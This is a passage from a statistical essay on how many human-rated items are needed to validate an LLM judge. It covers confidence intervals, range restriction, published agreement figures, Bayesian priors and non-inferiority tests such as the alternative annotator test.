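| ±0.20 in *z* | 0.46 to 0.71 | 65 | 93 | 123 |

The number of items needed rises from 105 to 260 because the corridor is narrower. Where the two versions allow almost the same range, as in the first and fifth rows, they need almost the same number of items. Schönbrodt and Perugini now prefer the version in *r*, which is also easier to interpret.

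Their best-known advice, that a sample should approach 250, is for correlations of about 0.2, which are typical in personality research. In the *r* version, the requirement for a corridor of ±0.10 falls from 252 items at a true correlation of 0.1 to 66 at 0.7. In the *z* version, it stays near 260 throughout. A judge whose true correlation is 0.6 needs about 105 items in the *r* version, though nobody knows the true value beforehand. This standard is stricter than most judge studies require, because the correlation has to enter the corridor and stay there as items are added. A team that fixes its sample size in advance only needs the final value to be close. If the true correlation is 0.6, about 70 items give an 80% chance that the final value is between 0.5 and 0.7. *fastpos*, a package for the statistics program R, calculates the settling point for other correlations and corridors.

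### Reports that share a brief or a system

Fisher's formula assumes that the items are independent draws from the population of interest. MaRGen's twenty reports came from one system and the same prompts, so the interval of 0.21 to 0.82 applies at best to more reports of that kind. It doesn't cover a different client or business question, and rating 200 reports on the same brief would narrow the interval without changing that. The interval also doesn't account for variation between pairs of reviewers.

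When a sample contains several reports on each of several briefs, the formula overstates how much information there is, because reports on the same brief tend to get similar scores. If there are *m* reports per brief, and shares *a* and *b* of the variation in the judge's scores and the human ratings lie between briefs, the sample is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,ab}$$

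independent reports when testing whether the overall correlation is zero. In Landesberg's chatbot data, these shares were 0.74 for the judge and 0.81 for the reference scores. With shares that large, twenty reports spread evenly over four briefs would be worth only about six independent ones. Landesberg dealt with the problem by resampling whole prompts, each with all its answers, to calculate the intervals. Four briefs are too few for that to work well.

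The number of systems limits how precisely we can estimate a correlation between system averages. Deutsch and colleagues tested several kinds of confidence interval on three collections of rated summaries. They repeatedly split the systems and source texts in half, calculated a 95% interval from one half and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half.

| How the interval was calculated | Share of intervals containing the other half's correlation |
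|---|---|
| Fisher's formula | 72% to 87% |
| Resampling source texts only | 58% to 70% |
| Resampling systems only | 76% to 81% |
| Resampling both | 82% to 98% |

Deutsch and colleagues compare these figures with 95%, but that target is too high. The other half's correlation also has sampling error, so an accurate 95% interval should contain it only about 83% of the time. By this standard, Fisher's formula did well on two collections (85% and 87%) and poorly on the third. Resampling only the texts failed on all three, because it doesn't account for how the correlation might change with other systems. Intervals that do account for this can be very wide. With SummEval's 16 systems, the interval for the tau between human ratings and a version of ROUGE ran from -0.09 to 0.84.

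### Outliers and bootstrap intervals

One unusual report can create most of a correlation in a small sample, and Fisher's formula won't reveal it. *Better Ways to Improve Standards in Brain-Behavior Correlation Analysis* discusses a dataset of 17 points with a few outliers and a correlation of 0.49. The formula gives an interval of 0.01 to 0.79, just above zero. A *bootstrap* interval runs from -0.19 to 0.87. It is calculated by drawing many new samples of 17 from the original points, with replacement, and finding the correlation in each. A difference like this between the two intervals is a warning that the data don't fit the formula's assumptions. A simpler check is to leave out each report in turn and see how far the correlation moves.

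The bootstrap is less useful as a replacement for the formula, because a small sample contains too little of the variation in the wider population. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises strongly against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, most of which were too narrow in simulations. In one demonstration that compared prompts on 20 items at a time, the simplest bootstrap interval contained the true difference between two prompts 88% of the time instead of the intended 95%, and a more elaborate version did so 82% of the time. These results concern averages and differences between averages, so they may not carry over exactly to correlations, but they are a good reason not to treat a bootstrap interval from 20 reports as the safer choice.

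### Choosing a judge after seeing the results

A confidence interval describes one analysis chosen in advance, but researchers using a model as a judge have many to choose from. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) combined three levels of prompt detail, four rating scales and ten models, giving 120 possible judges for a single rating task.

Suppose a team tests ten equally good judges on the same 20 reports and publishes the highest correlation. Each judge's true correlation with the average human rating is 0.4. If the errors in the ten measured correlations are independent, the highest will average about 0.65. In practice the errors are correlated, because the judges read the same reports and are compared with the same human ratings. If the correlation between errors is 0.5, the highest will still average a little under 0.6.

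The true differences between designs can also be small. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used more than 500 sentences per task and found that the level of prompt detail barely affected how closely judges agreed with people on whether a sentence was positive or negative (alphas of 0.963 to 0.964). The alphas for how toxic a sentence was ranged from 0.910 to 0.941. Prompts could matter more when judging a long report, but if the differences were this small, a test on 20 reports couldn't detect them, and the best-scoring prompt would have won mostly by luck.

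MaRGen reports fourteen correlations between the judge and people, comparing each of two scoring methods with seven human ratings. The Bonferroni correction, a common way to allow for several tests, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. It raises the headline p-value of 0.0051 to 0.010 if we count only the two methods, and to 0.071 if we count all fourteen correlations. The first count seems fairer, since overall quality was the natural rating to lead with and the fourteen tests overlap heavily. On that count, there is still evidence of some relation, but the size of the correlation remains doubtful.

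The evidence from these twenty reports that pairwise scoring beats individual scoring is weaker still, though the choice of pairwise scoring may well have been right. The two correlations, 0.60 and 0.30, use the same human ratings, so the comparison has to allow for the 0.43 correlation between the two methods. Williams' test, which does this, gives a p-value of about 0.17 on the published figures. However, the test often misses real differences. In simulations by Deutsch and colleagues, it almost never detected that a deliberately damaged version of ROUGE was worse than the original. They recommend a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two methods' scores many times to see how often a gap this large appears by chance, but it requires each report's scores from both methods.

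Reports used to tune a judge should stay out of the final comparison, and Arawjo counts even reading through disagreements and adjusting the prompt as tuning. A team with only 20 rated reports can use them to improve the judge or to measure it, but if it does both, the correlation will probably be too high.

### How the spread in quality changes the correlation

Correlations are higher when items vary more in quality. Suppose the judge's score is a fixed multiple of the human rating plus an error of constant size. A correlation of 0.6 means that human ratings account for 0.36 of the variance in the judge's scores and error for 0.64. If we now choose reports with half the spread in human ratings, the first part falls to a quarter of its size, 0.09, and the error stays at 0.64. The correlation becomes

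$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.64}} = 0.35$$

If we double the spread instead, the first part rises to 1.44, and the correlation becomes √(1.44/2.08) = 0.83. The general formula, with *u* for the new spread divided by the old one, is

$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(u^2 - 1)}}$$

The same judge, making errors of the same size, can thus look poor, decent or excellent depending on which reports people rate.

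Because of this *range restriction*, MaRGen's judge might reach a higher correlation on reports from several authors of varying skill than it did on its twenty reports, which were probably quite similar. We can't calculate how much higher, because nobody has measured how much the quality of such reports varies. A narrow range can also hide good agreement entirely. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), most of the judge's scores were within a point of the mean score from 16 human experts, but the judge and the experts both scored near the ceiling, which left little variance for a rank comparison.

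Published correlations often come from a wider range of quality than users will face. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) examined how well automatic scores rank summarization systems. On SummEval, Kendall's tau for BERTScore, which compares a summary's meaning with that of a reference text, was 0.77 over all pairs of systems but 0.42 on the fifth of pairs with the closest scores. For pairs less than 0.5 ROUGE points apart, about the size of improvement that papers at the time typically claimed, ROUGE's tau was 0.08 on SummEval and 0.0 on a second dataset. SummEval's 16 systems form only 120 pairs, so the closest fifth is 24 pairs and these values are imprecise, but a drop is expected when the range narrows.

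Researchers sometimes widen the range by sampling texts with high, middling and low automatic scores. In their earlier paper, Deutsch and colleagues compared a collection built this way with SummEval, which was not. They found generally higher correlations and narrower intervals in the first collection, and suspect that its mix of good and bad summaries was easier to score. If a judge will choose among similar drafts, the rated reports used to test it should also be similar to one another. A paper should also give the standard deviation of the human averages, so that readers can compare the spread with that of their own reports.

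### Planning the number of items

Fisher's formula also works in reverse. A team chooses the precision it needs, guesses the true correlation and works out how many reports to rate. If the aim is to show that the correlation is above some minimum, with an 80% chance of success, the number is

$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{z_{\text{expected}} - z_{\text{minimum}}}\right)^2$$

where both correlations are on the *z* scale. The table assumes a true correlation of 0.6.

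| Goal | Reports needed |
|---|---|
| An interval about 0.4 wide | 43 |
| An interval about 0.3 wide | 73 |
| An interval about 0.2 wide | 160 |
| 80% chance that the whole interval lies above 0.4 | about 110 |
| 80% chance that the whole interval lies above 0.5 | about 380 |

Estimating the correlation takes more reports when the judge is weaker. If the true correlation is 0.3, a confidence interval 0.2 wide requires about 320 reports. Two reviewers who each take half an hour per report would need a combined 160 hours to rate 160 reports. Many teams don't have that much reviewer time, but they can choose a less ambitious goal before collecting the ratings and describe the result in terms of that goal.

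The smaller item counts recommended in the literature are usually meant for other purposes. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-rated items per condition, with an absolute minimum of 15, but those ratings are used to correct an average of judge scores. A correlation of 0.6 from 30 items still has a confidence interval of 0.31 to 0.79. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) also plans for a study in which the judge supplements human raters. The judge scores every item, people rate a subsample, and the team collects more human ratings for the types of evaluation where the judge predicts those ratings poorly. A formal test of whether a judge may replace a rater has its own requirements for the number of items.

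Extra judge scores also help in estimating a correlation between system averages, and they cost little. Deutsch and colleagues found that scoring every text automatically, instead of only the texts people had rated, narrowed the intervals by 51% on SummEval and 16% on the other dataset. The remaining uncertainty came largely from the human ratings.

A team with more reports than it can rate can also choose the sample carefully. *Metric Match*, a method from Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, looks for a small set that is typical of the whole collection:

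1. The judge and several other models score every report.
2. The team calculates the average correlation between the judge and the other models over the whole collection.
3. It draws 20 random subsets of the size it can afford and repeats the calculation for each.
4. People rate the subset whose figure is closest to the one for the whole collection.

The method assumes that if a judge's agreement with other models is typical on a subset, its agreement with people will be typical there too. This assumption is untested in each new setting. Unell and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, including SummEval, with 15 sets of human ratings and five judges, for a total of 75 combinations. On average, it reduced the error in the estimated agreement by 18.7% compared with random selection, and it needed 32.5% fewer human ratings for the same accuracy.

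The benefit in any single study is modest. With 20 rated items, the method's average error for Spearman's correlation was lower than that of random selection in 96% of the combinations, but in individual trials it came closer than random selection to the right answer only 56% of the time. Because the items are no longer sampled at random, the usual confidence interval also doesn't strictly apply. MaRGen could have used the method cheaply, since a report costs about a dollar to generate, but its correlation would still have come from only 20 reports.

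### What twenty items are good for

Twenty items can show that a judge is very good or very bad. A correlation of 0.9 has an interval of 0.76 to 0.96, which is precise enough for most purposes, and a correlation of 0 would rule out anything above 0.44. Values in between, such as 0.6, are common in judge studies, but with twenty items they don't show clearly how good the judge is.

A sample this size also makes a good pilot. Reading the reports the judge and panel scored most differently may reveal that the judge can't read the charts, that the reviewers understood "feasibility" differently, or that nearly every report got a 7. The ratings also give a first estimate of how much quality varies, which helps in planning the main study. But they can't show which of two decent prompts is better, or on which quality dimension the judge is weakest. MaRGen's twenty reports were enough to justify a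 larger check on new reports, ideally a hundred or more from several briefs.

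## What larger studies find for written work

MaRGen's sample is only twenty reports, so the judge's true correlation with human ratings of writing could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. Larger studies help narrow this range by showing which values are common. Correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 are common, but some careful studies find much higher ones and others find no correlation.

### Student essays

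Essays have attracted the most research. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. Most of the writers were undergraduates or secondary school pupils, and 53 of the studies used essays in English. The models that did the scoring are old by now, with GPT-4 used in 32 studies and GPT-3.5 in 22.

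Correlations from 22 of the studies ranged from 0.05 to 0.91, with many between 0.50 and 0.80. Weighted kappas from another 38 studies ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Most were above 0.30, but many were below 0.70, the value testing specialists prefer for automated scoring. Li, Chen and colleagues recorded a correlation only if a study gave no kappa, so the kappas and correlations come from different studies. The lower kappas therefore don't measure how much agreement is lost when absolute scores count.

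They did not calculate an overall average. Some studies reported only their best result, some an average, and some a range over dozens of prompts and models. Results could vary as widely within one study as between studies. In one study, the correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.83 depending on the model.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any scores, which left less room for selective reporting. Twelve models released between late 2024 and early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. The models' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Their severity varied far more. On the Brazilian exam's 1,000-point scale, the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average.

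Two trained raters had scored each English essay. On three of the four English sets, the judges were less accurate than a second trained rater. Differences in severity probably explain much of this, since the judges' average scores were spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two human raters differed by about 1%. Each Brazilian essay has only one published set of human scores, with no record of who gave them, so nobody can calculate a ceiling for those correlations.

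*Evaluating the consistency between human raters and three AI systems* (2026) also found that the human raters were consistent with one another, as were the AI systems, but that agreement between people and AI was only moderate.

### Twenty datasets with one method

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on 20 existing collections of human ratings. The benchmark, JUDGE-BENCH, has over 70,000 items, most of them much shorter than a report. The models received the same instructions as the human raters where those instructions were available.

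For ratings on a scale, GPT-4o did best, with a mean Spearman's correlation of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.21 across datasets. The table gives some of its results. The last column is the average correlation between one person's ratings and the combined ratings of the panel.

| Texts rated | GPT-4o with the panel | One person with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| English-German translations, 2020 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
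| News summaries (NewsRoom) | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Conversations on set topics | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| English-German translations, 2023 | 0.22 | not given |

The last column, which Bavaresco and colleagues call an upper bound, isn't a ceiling in the sense used earlier, and GPT-4o exceeded it on the recipes. A judge's performance can't safely be predicted from the type of task, since the same model got 0.63 in one translation row and 0.22 in the other, on the same pair of languages.

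All the models correlated better with non-experts than with experts, whereas in the SummEval result the judge's scores tracked the experts' ratings but not the crowd's. Narayanan compared two panels on the same summaries. Bavaresco and colleagues compared averages over different datasets, so the texts that experts rated may have been harder to judge.

The models also agreed better with people about human-written text than about machine-written text. *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal case solutions whose judges included GPT-5.4-mini, found a similar gap on a single task. The correlation for correctness of the result was 0.76 on solutions by people and 0.62 on solutions by language models. Model judges may overrate writing that resembles their own, or the machine-written solutions may vary less in quality, which alone would lower the correlation. In either case, results from student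 essays probably overstate slightly how well models would agree with people about machine-written reports like MaRGen's.

### How well human evaluations repeat

A judge's correlation with one human panel is easier to interpret if we know how well a second panel would have reproduced the first one's results. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, took three published human evaluations that had each been repeated twice by other teams under closely matched conditions. They had groups of three or four open models, with 7 to 104 billion parameters, do the same rating tasks. The table shows Pearson's correlations between system averages.

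| Texts and quality rated | Systems | Original and first repeat | Original and second repeat | Original and LLM groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking explanations, coverage | 3 | 1.00 | -0.54 | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| Meeting summaries, informativeness | 7 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| Basketball reports, coherence | 5 | 0.93 | -0.57 | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Basketball reports, conciseness | 5 | 0.87 | -0.62 | 0.98 to 0.99 |
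| Basketball reports, grammaticality | 5 | 0.91 | -0.42 | 0.70 to 0.83 |

In every row, one repeat confirms the original and the other contradicts it, so a careful team can follow the same procedure and get the opposite ranking. Huidrom and Belz chose these three for their contradictory repeats, so the rows don't show that half of all human evaluations fail to repeat. They suspect that some of the odd results come from processing mistakes, such as matching scores to the wrong texts or reversing their signs.

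They also propose using LLM judges to decide which repeat to trust, since the models agreed with one another and with the original. This agreement is a reasonable prompt to check the repeat that disagrees for mistakes, but it is weaker as proof, because language models can share biases and a correlation between so few systems can easily be high by chance. With three systems, two unrelated sets of scores will correlate at 0.95 or more about one time in ten.

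### Reports and other professional work

Large studies of long documents are rare because expert reading is slow. Each annotator spent roughly tens of hours grading each investment report in *Deep FinResearch Bench*. The studies closest to MaRGen's situation are therefore fairly small. On DEER's 45 research reports, for example, judges with expert guidance had a correlation of 0.73 with the experts, compared with 0.81 among the experts themselves.

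*InsightPro* (2026) tested a much newer judge, GPT-6 Astra, on 72 machine-generated research ideas from 12 fields. Three experts rated the ideas on six dimensions. The judge's average correlation with the experts was 0.59, and the experts' average correlation with one another was 0.57. Weaker judges had lower correlations, down to 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B. If 0.59 is a correlation with single experts, the judge did as well as an expert. If it is a correlation with the average of all three, the judge did worse than a fourth expert, who would be expected to reach about 0.67.

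GPT-4o averaged 0.50 in 2024 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.59 in late 2026, but the tasks differ, so the small gap doesn't measure two years of progress. Noise in the human ratings also limits how high the newer figure could go. When experts' ratings correlate at 0.57 with one another, even a perfect judge could expect a correlation of only about 0.75 with a single expert.

Experts disagreed even more about the ten pairs of AI-written research reports in *The Alien Space of Science*. Two experts chose the same report 58% of the time, while the judge and an expert did so 68% of the time. The judge also matched the majority of five experts on eight of the ten pairs. The judge's higher agreement rate is less impressive because the experts' own rate was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

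Recent models can also fail to track expert judgment at all. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical specialists compared pairs of answers to doctors' questions, and several language models then judged the same pairs. GPT-5.5's average correlation with the specialists was -0.20 (Kendall's tau), which the study attributes to the model's strong preference for its own answers. Combining several models raised the correlation only to -0.07. Such results seem to be unusual in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that agreement with experts was often moderate to strong where researchers had checked it.

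### OpenAI's GDPval grader

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, includes one of the largest comparisons on professional documents. Experts compared a model's work with a professional's work on the same task, without being told which was which. The experts in the project had an average of 14 years' experience, and each comparison took over an hour. The team also built an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons on a public set of 220 tasks.

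A preference for the model's work counts as 1, a preference for the professional's work as 0, and a tie as 0.5. With *H* for the expert's verdict and *G* for the grader's, agreement on one comparison is

$$A = 1 - |H - G|$$

On average, the grader agreed with a single expert 65.7% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Picking winners at random would give 50% agreement, so the grader's margin over chance was about three-quarters as large as the experts'.

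Both figures were highest for the weakest models, whose work experts nearly always rejected. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, as with the lopsided chatbot comparisons described earlier. The grader agreed less with experts on work from OpenAI's own stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues suspect that it favoured output like its own. They also excluded 12 tasks that it could not grade reliably, such as those requiring internet access, and did not consider it a full substitute for experts.

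OpenAI no longer accepts requests for this hosted grading, according to EvalScope's *GDPval*, a guide to running the test with other software. Comparison by human experts remains the standard. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the original GPT-5 model. Anyone who rebuilds the grader will need a newer model, and the 65.7% figure won't apply to it.

### Why the figures can't simply be averaged

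A judge's measured agreement with experts can vary widely depending on the statistic. *Mind2Report* (2026), which like MaRGen is about commercial reports, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge structure, hallucination and consistency. It gives an agreement rate of 0.94 between the judge and experts, but the Spearman's correlation between the structure score and the experts' rating of quality was only 0.62.

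An even higher figure, 97.5%, comes from *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026). Five annotators read ten cases, saw the judge's score and reasoning on each of 254 criteria, and marked them as reasonable or unreasonable. People may accept a 7 as reasonable even if they would have given a 5. This design tests whether the judge's scores are defensible, so the result shouldn't be averaged with correlations from independent ratings.

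Human panels differ in size as well as expertise. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* compared its judge with the mean rating of 16 experts, which is more stable than the mean of the two or three raters used in most studies.

*EuroExec* (2026), which tested models on business decisions, reports a similar advantage for its judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and attributes it to the judge's more extreme scores. A wider spread alone doesn't raise a correlation, so the judge must also have separated good work from bad more consistently than single evaluators did, or the evaluation must have compared its scores with a more stable target.

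The range of quality matters just as much. One of the seven "systems" in Huidrom and Belz's meeting summaries was a person, whose summaries scored far above the rest. Without the human summaries, the LLM groups' correlations with the original ratings, recalculated from the published averages, fall from 0.89–0.97 to 0.21–0.57. The original ratings and those from the successful repeat still correlate at 0.88. Most of the LLM judges' apparent success therefore came from recognising that the human summaries were better, and they were much worse at ranking the six machines.

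The published figures aren't a random sample. Researchers may report their best prompt, and teams that build a system often check the judge they have already used to evaluate it. Many results also come from the same texts. An earlier review cited by Li, Chen and colleagues found that 14 of 29 essay-scoring studies used one dataset, ASAP, which also supplied Sunkavalli's English essays. Because those 14 studies share a dataset, they provide much less information about other kinds of writing than studies of different texts would.

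### Combining the base rate with twenty reports

The larger studies can still inform a rough starting estimate, or *prior*, which we then adjust using the new data. Suppose, for example, that before seeing MaRGen's results we expect a correlation of about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25 on Fisher's *z* scale. This prior implies a 95% probability that the true correlation is between 0.06 and 0.78.

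Each source of information gets a weight equal to one divided by its variance. The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert the prior's 0.5 to *z* = 0.549. Its weight is 1/0.25² = 16.
2. Convert the measured 0.6 to *z* = 0.693. With 20 reports, its weight is 20 − 3 = 17.
3. Take the weighted average, (16 × 0.549 + 17 × 0.693)/33 = 0.623, and convert it back to a correlation of 0.55.
4. Find the standard deviation, 1/√33 = 0.174. Going 1.96 standard deviations either way and converting back gives a 95% range of 0.27 to 0.75.

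The estimate falls slightly, from 0.60 to 0.55, and the range is somewhat narrower than the 0.21 to 0.82 from the twenty reports alone. The prior counts for about as much as 19 more reports.

The prior is a judgement because no study gives a pooled average. Its centre is close to JUDGE-BENCH's average for GPT-4o and to Sunkavalli's results. It is at the low end of the common range for essays because published results are probably biased upwards. The prior's width is also plausible, since JUDGE-BENCH's standard deviation of 0.21 between datasets corresponds to about 0.28 on the *z* scale near a correlation of 0.5, though some of that spread comes from sampling error.

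Some readers may prefer a different centre for the prior. With the same standard deviation, a prior centred on 0.3 gives an estimate of 0.47, and one centred on 0.7 gives 0.65. MaRGen's 0.60 was the higher of two methods' results, and none of these estimates corrects for that, which is a reason to lean towards the lower ones.

The choice of prior would matter much less in a larger study. If a study of 100 reports found a correlation of 0.6, the same three priors would give estimates from 0.56 to 0.62. The prior centred on 0.5 would give a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.69.

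## Testing whether the judge may replace a rater

Even if a larger study showed that MaRGen's judge has a true correlation of 0.55 with human ratings, we couldn't tell from that alone whether the judge may replace a reviewer. Some researchers use a fixed cut-off. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) required a correlation of at least 0.80, which 36 of its 54 judges reached. Only 27 of those 36 also reached its top tier, which required agreeing with the human raters at least about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

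The raters in that study agreed very closely (their average kappa was 0.80), so a correlation of 0.80 was a fairly lenient cut-off. It would be almost impossible to meet on MaRGen, where the highest achievable correlation with the two reviewers' average is about 0.83 and a third reviewer could expect to reach only 0.61. A sensible cut-off therefore has to depend on how well people do on the same items. We can test this by asking whether the judge is at least nearly as good as one more human rater.

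The right tool here is *non-inferiority testing*, which medical researchers use to compare a cheaper or gentler treatment with the standard one. The team first chooses a margin, the largest loss it would accept in return for the savings. It then assumes that the judge is worse than a human rater by at least that margin, and accepts the judge only if the data make this assumption implausible. A small sample therefore makes the judge harder to accept. An ordinary significance test is the wrong tool because it starts from the assumption that the judge and the rater are equally good. With twenty reports, it will rarely turn up evidence against that assumption, and a team could mistake the lack of evidence for proof that the two are equal.

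A stricter alternative is *equivalence testing*, which also rejects a judge for agreeing with the raters too closely. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replaced each rater in turn with a language model and tested whether agreement within the group stayed about the same. The model passed on film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on labels for the truth of political claims (p = 0.155). Equivalence testing suits studies meant to imitate human variation. For grading reports, it makes little sense to reject a judge because it follows the panel's shared opinion more steadily than a typical person does.

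### The alternative annotator test

The best-known non-inferiority test for LLM judges comes from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The "alt-test", as they call it, extends the leave-one-out comparison from correlations to single items:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, measure how far the absent rater's score is from the remaining raters' scores, and how far the judge's score is from them.
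3. Find the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the rater, and the share on which the rater is at least as close as the judge. A tie counts for both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the rater's share minus a margin *ε*.
5. Repeat for every rater, and correct the p-values for the number of tests.
6. Count the raters the judge has beaten. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

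For numerical scores, the distance in step 2 is the root mean square difference. With *m* raters, and $h_{ik}$ for rater *k*'s score on item *i*, the distance of a score *s* when rater *j* is absent is

$$\text{distance}_i(s) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k \neq j}(s - h_{ik})^2}$$

Here is an invented example with three raters, in which we leave out rater A:

| Report | Rater B | Rater C | Rater A (left out) | Judge | A's distance | Judge's distance | Closer |
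|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | Judge |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 1.0 | 3.2 | Rater A |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Tie |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3.2 | 1.4 | Judge |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | Rater A |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Tie |

The judge is at least as close as rater A on four of the six reports, and rater A is at least as close as the judge on four, so both shares are 0.67. For the test, give each report a value $D_i$ of 1 if the rater is closer, -1 if the judge is closer and 0 for a tie. With $\bar{D}$ for the mean of these values and $s_D$ for their standard deviation,

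$$t = \frac{\bar{D} - \varepsilon}{s_D/\sqrt{n}}$$

and a strongly negative *t* is evidence for the judge. Six reports are far too few, but suppose the same pattern continued over 60. With a margin of 0.2, *t* would be -1.88 and the p-value 0.032.

That would normally be significant, but three raters mean three tests. The tests also overlap, because each rater belongs to the comparison group when another is absent. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which allows for this. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and gives the *i*th one the limit

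$$\frac{i}{m} \times \frac{0.05}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}}$$

Find the largest p-value that is within its limit. The judge beats the rater with that p-value and every rater with a smaller p-value. For three raters, the limits are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027, in order from the smallest p-value to the largest. If all three p-values were 0.032, the judge would beat no raters and fail. With 90 reports and the same pattern, each p-value would be 0.012 and the judge would beat all three raters. A judge as good as the raters can therefore fail because the sample is too small.

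Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained raters such as students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The margin grows with the cost of a rating because a team may reasonably give up more accuracy to avoid a larger expense. They ask for at least three raters and say that 50 to 100 items are usually enough, although a margin of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150. They tested six models from the GPT-4o generation on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with at least one prompting method.

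### A judge can pass with a correlation of 0.10

The alt-test compares actual scores, so its result can differ sharply from a correlation. The table shows two of the models on SummEval's 1,600 summaries, with three experts and a margin of 0.2. A judge had to beat two of the three experts to pass.

| Dimension | GPT-4o, *r* with experts | Experts GPT-4o beat | Mistral 7B, *r* with experts | Experts Mistral beat |
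|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.47 | 3 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Consistency | 0.62 | 0 | 0.10 | 3 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Relevance | 0.37 | 0 | 0.16 | 1 |

On consistency with the source article, GPT-4o failed with a correlation of 0.62, while Mistral passed with 0.10. The experts gave 89% of summaries a 5. Mistral gave a 5 to 97%, so it usually matched them, while GPT-4o gave a 5 to only 34%. Mistral's pass therefore doesn't show that it can find the few inconsistent summaries. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always answered 5 would also pass. They suggest giving more weight to items with rare scores, so that such a judge's ties on the common score count for less.

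GPT-4o failed partly because of how it used the rating scale, which a better prompt can change. Adding four rated examples to the prompt brought most of the models' scores closer to the experts' distribution. In repeated samples of 100 ratings, the average share of experts that GPT-4o-mini beat rose from 0 to 0.77, while the correlation rose only from 0.49 to 0.60.

If only the order of the reports matters, a team can convert each person's scores and the judge's scores to ranks and run the test on the ranks. MaRGen would have to do this, because its pairwise scores run from -1 to 1 while its reviewers scored from 1 to 10.

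### AltRA-Test

The alt-test requires each rater to score many items, which large projects often can't arrange. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each compared only ten pairs of texts, so the test for any one person had almost no chance of reaching significance. The study instead reported how often, on average, the judge did at least as well as the rater left out. This average is a useful description, but it doesn't test whether replacement is justified.

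Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed the need for shared raters. Their test uses Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, and never needs to know who gave which rating:

1. Draw a new sample of items from the original ones, with replacement.
2. For each item, draw *k* of its human ratings at random. Three is the usual number.
3. Make a copy of this panel and swap one human rating per item for the judge's.
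4. Calculate the agreement of the all-human panel, $R_h$, and of the mixed panel, $R_m$.
5. Calculate $R_m - R_h + \varepsilon$, the change in agreement plus the margin.
6. Repeat several hundred times. The judge passes if the value is above zero in at least 95% of the samples.

The margin depends on how much people disagree:

$$\varepsilon = c\,\frac{k_c}{k}\,(1 - R_h)$$

The constant *c* is the largest proportional increase in disagreement that the team will accept. Omar and colleagues recommend 0.1. They set this value using panels of three, so $k_c = 3$ and the fraction has no effect when *k* is also 3. For larger panels, the fraction shrinks the margin because swapping one rating out of ten changes agreement less than swapping one out of three.

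Suppose three people agree at 0.60. The margin is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, so the mixed panel's agreement may fall to 0.56. The panel's disagreement may therefore rise by 10%, but only two of its three pairs include the judge, so disagreement in those two pairs can be 15% higher than between people. If the judge uses each score about as often as people do, its agreement with a person could then be as low as 0.54.

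The estimate of a judge's effect on agreement must also be certain enough to rule out a loss larger than the margin. On SummEval, the experts' agreement was 0.60, and replacing an expert with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, using its best prompt, lowered it to 0.58. That loss was half the margin, but the estimate was too uncertain for the model to pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.65 and passed.

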